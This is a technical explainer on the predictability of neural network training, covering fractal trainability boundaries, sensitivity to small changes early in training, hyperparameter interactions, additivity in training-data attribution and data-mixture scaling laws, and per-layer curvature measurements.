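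The predictions depend on a clear separation between slow growth and fast adjustment. With larger initial weights, the steps overlap and the loss curve becomes smooth. In a large model that learns many things at once, the average loss can fall smoothly even if each ability appears suddenly. The loss on a particular type of example may therefore plateau while the average keeps falling.

### A ragged border between success and failure

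Even a complete list of variables may not be enough to predict training if tiny differences in them lead to different outcomes. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 272 weights. He varied the learning rates of its two layers over a fine grid and coloured each point by whether training converged or diverged. He then zoomed in on the border between the two outcomes about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time.

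The border showed new detail at every scale across more than ten orders of magnitude, until rounding errors dominated. Sohl-Dickstein found the same with ReLU units, with no nonlinearity, with small batches and with a single training example.

A smooth curve has a dimension of 1 and a filled area has a dimension of 2. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports that Sohl-Dickstein's borders have fractal dimensions between 1.17 and 1.98. The higher the dimension, the less it helps to measure the learning rates more precisely. If a learning rate is uncertain by ε, the share of settings whose outcome is uncertain is roughly proportional to ε^(2−D) for a border of dimension D. Knowing the learning rates ten times more precisely removes 90% of the uncertain cases for a smooth border and 85% for D = 1.17, but less than 5% for D = 1.98.

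Even simple loss functions can produce such a border. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) adds a cosine ripple to simple loss functions and finds that a fractal border appears once the ripple is strong enough to make the loss non-convex, meaning that its curvature is negative in places.

The result matters most close to the border. Sohl-Dickstein chose the regions for his images by hand, and large areas on either side have a predictable outcome. When only the last layer trains, the problem is linear regression and the border is not fractal. His test for convergence was also lenient, since a run passed if its average loss over the last 20 steps was below its initial loss. But as he points out, the best hyperparameters are often near the border, so good tuning tends to lead to settings where forecasts are least reliable.

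### Small changes early in training

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) asked whether a tiny change to the weights leads to a different network even when training succeeds. They trained an image classifier up to some point, copied it, slightly changed the weights of one copy and continued training both on the same batches. They also removed every other source of randomness, so any difference at the end had to come from that change.

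To compare the final networks, they measured the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss barrier is how far the loss rises above the level expected from the two ends. If there is no barrier, the two networks probably lie in the same valley of the loss.

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. A change of the same size after 0.5% of training had a much smaller effect. Halfway through training, a change had to be about 10% of the scale of the initial weights to produce a barrier. Reordering the hidden units to match the two networks as closely as possible did not remove the barriers, so the networks had probably learned different functions rather than the same function with the units in a different order.

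Fort and colleagues found a similar early period when they trained copies of a network on different batches. Copies that separated after the first two to five epochs ended up in the same valley. But training doesn't always become more stable as it goes on. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT on two language tasks, the version with the most pre-training had the largest barriers.

The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, although a linear approximation predicts that it would in an unstable system. Jiménez-González and colleagues found exponential growth, but with full-batch training and much higher learning rates. How fast two runs separate in one setup is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead one can predict training in another.

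### Individual and average predictability

Kwok and colleagues' results show that nobody can predict which weights a run will end with or exactly which images it will get wrong. They don't show a loss of predictability on average, because the networks they compared had reached similar accuracy. The central flow similarly predicts the variance of the oscillations but not the oscillations themselves.

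If runs that differ only in their random seed end with almost the same loss, sensitivity to small changes can't explain a bad forecast of that loss. For example, the multi-power law's errors were several times larger than the differences in loss between seeds, so most of the error came from the formula.

If the repeated runs split into groups, their average can be misleading. Suppose 30% of runs with the same settings diverge and stay at 10% accuracy, while the others reach 90%. The average accuracy is 66%, far from the result of any run. Here one can hope to predict the probability of divergence and the accuracy of the runs that don't diverge. Near a fractal border, even this probability can depend on how precisely one specifies the learning rate.

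### Remedies and their costs

The best remedy is to add the missing variable, when it is known. Measuring optimiser state takes almost no extra computation, but measuring sharpness takes more. If one sharpness measurement takes as much computation as 30 training steps, measuring every 100 steps adds 30% to the run's computation, and measuring every 1,000 steps adds 3%. The longer interval would miss the growth of the oscillations in the first example, which took about 200 steps. A sensible compromise is to measure rarely at first and more often as the sharpness approaches the limit.

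Past values of the logged variables can replace a missing variable without any new measurements. They work best in undisturbed runs, because after a sudden change to the weights, the old readings describe a state that no longer exists, and the forecast is unreliable until enough new readings have come in. An improvement from adding past values also doesn't prove that a variable is missing. If the readings are noisy, averaging several of them gives a better estimate of the present value, which can improve the forecast even when it depends only on the present value. Repeating the test with larger measurement batches helps distinguish the two explanations, since the improvement will shrink if it comes only from averaging out noise and remain if it comes from a missing variable.

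When the rule changes during training, one can fit a separate model to each phase. This is easiest when theory predicts where the change happens. For full-batch training, gradient flow is a good model below the stability limit, but at the limit the model must also include the size of the oscillations. Elsewhere one has to infer the phases from data, for example with a hidden Markov model. Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for each model, especially for rare phases such as the approach to a failure. A forecaster also may not recognise a new phase until it is well under way.

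When small differences decide the outcome, the forecast should be a probability distribution, which takes many repeated runs to estimate. If 10% of runs fail, estimating that rate to within about 3 percentage points takes 100 runs, which is practical for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. Developers of large models have to estimate the probabilities from smaller models, and one large run is not enough to check those estimates, because a 10% chance of failure is compatible with either outcome.

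## Where additivity fails: interacting settings, data and layers

The regression model with 100 equal curvatures contains an exact case of two settings whose effects don't add. By the formula that Bordelon and Pehlevan give, each step multiplies the expected squared error by

1 − 2η + η² + 101η²/B

where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. The table shows this factor for two values of each.

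| | Batch size 1 | Batch size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.01 | 0.9902 | 0.9811 |
| Learning rate 0.02 | 1.0008 | 0.9644 |

Starting from the top left, doubling the learning rate raises the factor by 0.0106, and increasing the batch size to 10 lowers it by 0.0091. If these effects added, making both changes would give 0.9917, slightly worse than making neither, but the true factor is 0.9644. After 100 steps, 2.7% of the error remains, compared with an additive forecast of 43%.

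The forecast fails because the best learning rate depends on the batch size. It is about 0.0098 for single examples and 0.09 for batches of 10, so 0.02 is too high in the first case and too low in the second. The same increase in the learning rate makes training diverge with single examples but speeds it up with batches of 10. Taking logarithms of the error doesn't help, because the effect changes sign with batch size.

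### Testing for interactions

People often tune a network by changing one setting at a time from a baseline. In the example this gives three of the four factors and misses the one that reveals the problem. A factorial design trains every combination. The interaction is then the effect of the learning rate at the larger batch size minus its effect at the smaller one:

(0.9644 − 0.9811) − (1.0008 − 0.9902) = −0.0273

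This would be zero if the effects were additive. Here it is larger than either separate effect.

Random seeds add noise to all four results. If the final loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.001, and each combination is run once, the interaction has a standard error of 0.002. A main effect, averaged over both values of the other setting, has a standard error of 0.001. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect therefore takes four times as many runs.

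The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of settings. Six settings with two values each have 64 combinations and 15 pairwise interactions. Testing a well-chosen half of the combinations is enough to estimate all 15 interactions, provided that interactions among four or more settings are negligible. However, two values per setting are too few to show whether a setting's effect is curved. If one learning rate is too low and the other too high by a similar amount, the learning rate will seem to have no effect.

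A curved effect can be mistaken for an interaction, as with the gap between ridge regression and boosted trees in the telemetry experiments. *Additive Belief-Network Models* (2013) defines an additive model as a sum of functions of any shape, one for each input. A U-shaped effect of the learning rate is therefore additive if the bottom of the U stays in the same place at every batch size.

One can distinguish a curved effect of a single input from an interaction between inputs by comparing two sets of boosted trees. If each tree makes only one split, it uses one input, so the sum of the trees is an additive model. Trees with two successive splits can also represent pairwise interactions. If the deeper trees predict new runs better after equally careful tuning, that is evidence of interaction.

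Holding out a whole region, such as all runs that combine a high learning rate with a large batch, is more informative than splitting the runs at random. A model with interactions then has to predict combinations that were not in the data used to fit it, which it can do only if it contains the right terms. In the regression example, a candidate library with η, η² and η²/B is enough to recover the formula from three of the four factors and predict the fourth exactly. A library with the plain product ηB would allow for an interaction, but in the wrong form.

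### Combining learning rate and batch size

Some interactions disappear with a better choice of variables. Logarithms turn products into sums, as with the successive discounts. In other cases, two settings affect training mainly through their ratio or product, so that one number can replace both.

Simon and colleagues describe a linear scaling rule for SGD. If one doubles both the learning rate η and the batch size B and takes half as many steps, the network follows nearly the same path. The ratio η/B then sets the strength of the noise, and training progress is measured by the number of examples processed rather than the number of steps.

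The regression formula shows why this works and where it stops working. Subtracting 1 from the factor and dividing by B gives the relative change in the error per example processed:

(η/B) × (−2 + η + 101η/B)

Apart from the single η in the brackets, this depends only on the ratio. Two steps with η = 0.01 and B = 1 multiply the error by 0.9805, and one step with η = 0.02 and B = 2 multiplies it by 0.9806. With both settings at ten times their original values, one step multiplies the error by 0.911, compared with 0.906 for ten small steps. With both at a hundred times their original values, one step multiplies it by 1.01, so training diverges, whereas a hundred small steps leave 37% of the error.

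In this model, the rule stops holding at a batch size near the gradient noise scale, which is 101. Beyond that, a larger batch removes little of the remaining noise, and the curvature limits the learning rate. A ratio fitted to small-batch runs is therefore unreliable for very large batches.

The right combination of batch size and learning rate also depends on the optimiser. If the batch size is multiplied by 16, the learning rate should be multiplied by 4 under the square-root rule for Adam mentioned earlier, but by 16 under the linear rule for SGD.

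### Learning rate, weight decay and an ideal gas

Learning rate and weight decay can combine into a product. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues studied this in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025), for networks whose output depends on the direction of the weight vector but not on its length r. Normalisation layers give many networks this property for most of their weights.

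In such a network the gradient is always at right angles to the weight vector, and its size is proportional to 1/r. Each noisy step therefore makes the vector slightly longer, by Pythagoras' theorem, while weight decay makes it shorter. Let v be the total variance of the gradient noise when r = 1, and let λ be the weight decay. Noise adds about η²v/r² to r² at each step, and weight decay removes about 2ηλr². The two balance when

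r⁴ = ηv/(2λ)

The direction of the weights changes at an effective learning rate of η/r². Inserting the balanced value of r gives

η/r² = √(2ηλ/v)

If v is constant, only the product ηλ matters for the direction, and therefore for the loss. A learning rate of 0.1 with a weight decay of 0.0005 should eventually give the same distribution of losses as 0.05 with 0.001, although the weight vector is 1.4 times longer in the first case.

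Sadrtdinov and colleagues express this in terms of a gas, with weight decay as pressure and r²/2 as volume. Temperature measures how widely the gradient noise spreads the weights, and it depends on ηλ. The weights then obey the ideal gas law, in which pressure times volume is proportional to temperature. Physicists derive that law for particles that don't interact, so their energies add up to the total. A network's loss is not a sum over its weights, yet these variables still follow the law, so summary variables can behave simply even when the weights' contributions to the loss aren't additive.

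The researchers tested the theory on a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights, which they made fully scale-invariant and trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps per setting. The length of the weight vector closely followed the prediction, except at high learning rates and strong weight decay, where the full-batch gradient, which the theory neglects, makes the vector longer than predicted.

The noise variance varied mainly with ηλ, so the product remained useful. However, the temperature did not always rise with ηλ. At a weight decay of 0.1, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to about 0.3 lowered the temperature, and raising it further increased the temperature again. A formula fitted to small values of ηλ would not predict this reversal.

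They also measured entropy, which is high when the weights spread over a large region. Thermodynamics predicts a particular difference between the effects of the learning rate and of weight decay on entropy, and the smoothed measurements matched this to within about 3%. This is good evidence for the combined variable but weaker evidence for the gas analogy, because the same prediction follows whenever the spread of directions and the noise variance depend only on ηλ and r⁴ is proportional to η/λ times that variance.

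All of this applies only once a network has trained at constant settings for long enough to reach the balance. That takes roughly 1/(4ηλ) steps, or 5,000 steps for a learning rate η of 0.1 and a weight decay λ of 0.0005. Until then, and after each change in the learning rate, the two settings have separate effects. The theory also doesn't cover momentum or Adam.

### Adding up the effects of training examples

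As with hyperparameters, we can ask whether the effects of training examples add. If they do, someone who knows how much each example contributes to a prediction can estimate the effect of removing a thousand examples by summing their contributions.

An influence function estimates one training example's contribution without retraining. It calculates how the trained model would respond to a tiny reduction in that example's weight in the loss, then extrapolates to removing it completely. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, compared sums of these estimates with the results of retraining. They used logistic regression on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups from each, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. Many groups contained similar examples, which should make additivity fail.

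The sums ranked the groups surprisingly well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. But they usually underestimated the size of the effect, sometimes by a lot. Redundancy explains why. When many copies of an example are present, removing one changes little because the others still hold the model in place. For a group of identical examples, Koh and colleagues show that the real effect on a prediction is approximately

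(sum of influences) / (1 − s)

where s is the share of the relevant curvature of the loss that the group supplies. If the group supplies half, the real effect is twice the sum. If it supplies 90%, the real effect is ten times the sum.

The ranking is reliable only if this correction is similar for all groups. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial cases in which the correction varied so much that the ranking failed, and others in which the predicted effect had the wrong sign. The high correlations on the datasets they tested are therefore not guaranteed on others, and the researchers left open whether neural networks behave the same way.

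Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) provide the best evidence that additive models can work for neural networks in *Datamodels*. They trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. For each test image, they used the lasso to predict the margin, the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The prediction is a constant plus a fixed contribution from each image in the network's training subset.

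On new random halves, the predictions correlated above 0.99 with the real margins, which were averaged over 100 networks per subset. Part of this correlation comes from pooling test images that differ in difficulty, but the relation also held for the test images that were examined individually. A harder test removed 10 to 1,280 training images chosen for their likely effect on one test image. The correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a dataset of satellite images. The kind of removal a datamodel predicted best depended on the size of the subsets it was fitted to, so the fitted contributions are not fixed properties of the images.

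### Why additivity often holds on the right scale

Using margin instead of accuracy probably matters a great deal. Suppose 11 training images help a network classify one test image. The log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong) are −3 without these images, and each image adds 1. With all 11, the log-odds are 8 and the probability of a correct answer is 99.97%.

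Removing one image lowers the probability by 0.06 percentage points. Eleven such effects would add up to 0.6 points, but removing all 11 images lowers the probability by 95 points. On the log-odds scale, each removal subtracts exactly 1, so the effects add perfectly. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses a more general example of this kind to explain why Ilyas and colleagues may have found such good additive fits.

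Saunshi and colleagues also give a way to measure how much of an outcome is not additive before fitting any datamodel. One trains networks on pairs of random subsets, multiplies the two outcomes in each pair, and averages the products. The pairs differ in their overlap ρ, which runs from 0 for independently chosen subsets to 1 for identical ones. The average is then

B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + B₃ρ³ + …

where B₀ is the squared mean outcome, B₁ is the variance due to separate effects, B₂ is the variance due to interactions between pairs, and so on. If the effects are additive, the average follows a straight line in ρ, and interactions bend it upwards. The number of networks needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of training examples.

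For almost half of 1,000 test images, interactions accounted for less than 10% of the total. The additive fit was worst for images near the boundary between two classes. The total includes B₀, the squared mean, which is partly why confidently classified images look additive. If an image has a mean margin of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, interactions can make up at most 1/26 of the total, or about 4%, even if none of the variation is additive. Dividing by the variance alone would be better for forecasting the effect of a change in the data.

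### Redundant and complementary data

Changing the scale is not enough when data sources are useful only in combination. A question might require four facts, each in a different group of training documents. The network answers correctly only if all four groups are present, so removing any one has the same effect as removing all four. If each group is present in a random half of the runs, the best additive model explains only 4/15 (27%) of the variance in the answers.

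With redundant sources, additivity fails in the opposite direction. If two groups contain the same fact, removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both makes the network fail. An additive model fitted to single removals would assign no value to either group.

One remedy is to add pairwise terms, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) does with a second-order expansion of the quantity being predicted. When choosing training data, one can then update each candidate's value based on the examples already chosen. But a group of 1,000 examples has 499,500 pairs, and pairwise terms can't fully describe a question whose answer depends on four facts together.

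*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses models built from products. Let zᵢ be 1 if group i is present and 0 if it is absent. The single product z₁z₂z₃z₄ then represents the four-way interaction in the question with four facts. A model with 24 groups and all interactions up to order four has 12,951 coefficients. A sum of R products, each with one linear factor per group, needs only 48R numbers and can represent interactions of any order.

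Heidari and colleagues tested this on a task in which small transformers had to combine three relations, and some training groups duplicated each other. With 512 training subsets, the product models predicted new subsets better than the additive, polynomial and other baselines did with 1,024. One version had 89% less squared error than the additive model. But the researchers designed this task to contain strong interactions. When they fine-tuned a language model on factual associations, R² rose from 0.579 to 0.668, so the unexplained variance fell by about a fifth.

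These results are compatible with the success of additive datamodels on CIFAR-10. A random half of 50,000 images nearly always contains some images of every common type, so redundancy changes little from one subset to the next. A random half of only 24 large groups can easily leave out every copy of a fact.

### Mixtures of data sources

Developers of large models usually choose what proportion of the data comes from each source, rather than choosing individual examples. The proportions must sum to 1, so a standard factorial design is impossible. Raising the share of code means lowering the share of something else, so the measured effect of code depends on what it replaced.

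Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, compare two formulas for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. The additive law is

loss = E + 1/(Σ C_i h_i^γ_i) + A/N^α + B/D^β

where h_i is the proportion of source i. Only the second term depends on the mixture, so the best mixture is the same for every model size and training length. The proportions themselves still interact, because the formula takes the reciprocal of their sum. In the joint law, A and B also depend on the mixture, so the best mixture can change with scale. If the additive law is right, a developer can tune the mixture on a small model and reuse it.

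The joint law contains the additive law as a special case, so when fitted properly it matches the runs used for fitting at least as well. With seven text sources, the joint law has 33 constants and the additive law has 19. Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on models of 3 and 7 billion. The joint law predicted the loss on scientific papers better (an average error of 1.62% against 2.09%). The additive law did better on books (0.80% against 1.19%), code from GitHub (1.17% against 2.51%) and two collections of web text.

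This is why an interaction term should be included only if it improves predictions on held-out runs. Scale and mixture may really interact, but estimating the interaction adds error, which grows with extrapolation. The test covered only five combinations of model size and mixture, so it doesn't show which law is right. In practice the choice may not matter much, since the mixtures the two laws recommended for larger multimodal models performed about equally well.

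*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) lists several other formulas that make effects additive on different scales. RegMix predicts the loss as a weighted sum of the data sources' proportions. An exponential law subtracts a fixed floor from the loss, and the proportions' effects add in the logarithm of the remainder. BiMix multiplies a term for the amount of data by a term for the source's own proportion, so the effects of the two terms add in the logarithm of the whole loss.

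These choices lead to different forecasts. Suppose that doubling the share of code lowers the loss on code from 2.0 to 1.8 in a short run. In a longer run where the loss would otherwise be 1.5, the additive law of Shukor and colleagues predicts 1.3 and BiMix predicts 1.35. One long run with the new mixture would help decide between them if the difference between the two forecasts is large compared with the variation between seeds.

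### Adding measurements across layers

Software often logs the weight norm, gradient norm and curvature of each layer separately. The squared weight norms of the layers add up exactly to the squared weight norm of the whole network, and the same is true of the squared gradient norms. The norms themselves don't add, so two layers with gradient norms of 3 and 4 give a total norm of 5, not 7.

For a small step of gradient descent, the loss falls by about η times the squared gradient norm, so each layer's share of this fall is well defined. Larger steps also involve curvature, and then the layers interact. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the weights of two layers, the second-order part of the change in the loss is

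½Δ₁ᵀH₁₁Δ₁ + ½Δ₂ᵀH₂₂Δ₂ + Δ₁ᵀH₁₂Δ₂

Here H₁₁ and H₂₂ are the Hessian blocks for each layer, and H₁₂ contains the second derivatives with respect to one weight from each layer. Measuring the layers separately misses the last term.

The simplest example is a network with one weight per layer, a and w, whose output aw should equal 1. The loss is ½(aw − 1)², and training has reached a = w = 1. Raising either weight by 0.1 increases the loss by 0.005, so additivity predicts an increase of 0.01 for raising both, but the actual increase is 0.022. If one weight rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1, the loss increases by only 0.00005, because the two changes almost cancel in the output.

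Each layer has a curvature of 1 on its own, but the sharpness of the network is 2. A chain of 50 such layers, all with weights of 1, has a sharpness of 50. If the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, the sharpness of the network lies between the largest layer sharpness and the sum of the layer sharpnesses. The trace of the Hessian is always exactly the sum of the layers' traces. Per-layer measurements are therefore enough to calculate the average curvature, but they give only a range for the sharpness, which determines the stability limit.

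Layers also influence each other during training, so their logs can contain less information than they seem to. Simon and colleagues describe a conservation law for networks without nonlinearities. Under gradient flow, W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays constant, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of consecutive layers, so the difference between their squared norms is constant too. If the starting norms are logged, one layer's later norm determines all the others, and a regression can't identify which layer's norm predicts the outcome.

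Intervening on single layers can also mislead. In the example with two weights, a learning rate of 1.5 is above the stability limit of 1, so training is unstable near the solution. Freezing either layer makes training stable, because the limit is 2 when only one layer is trained. Someone who tested only one layer would blame that layer, and someone who added the two effects would count the same instability twice. A factorial test that freezes neither layer, each layer separately, and both would show that the instability comes from training them together.
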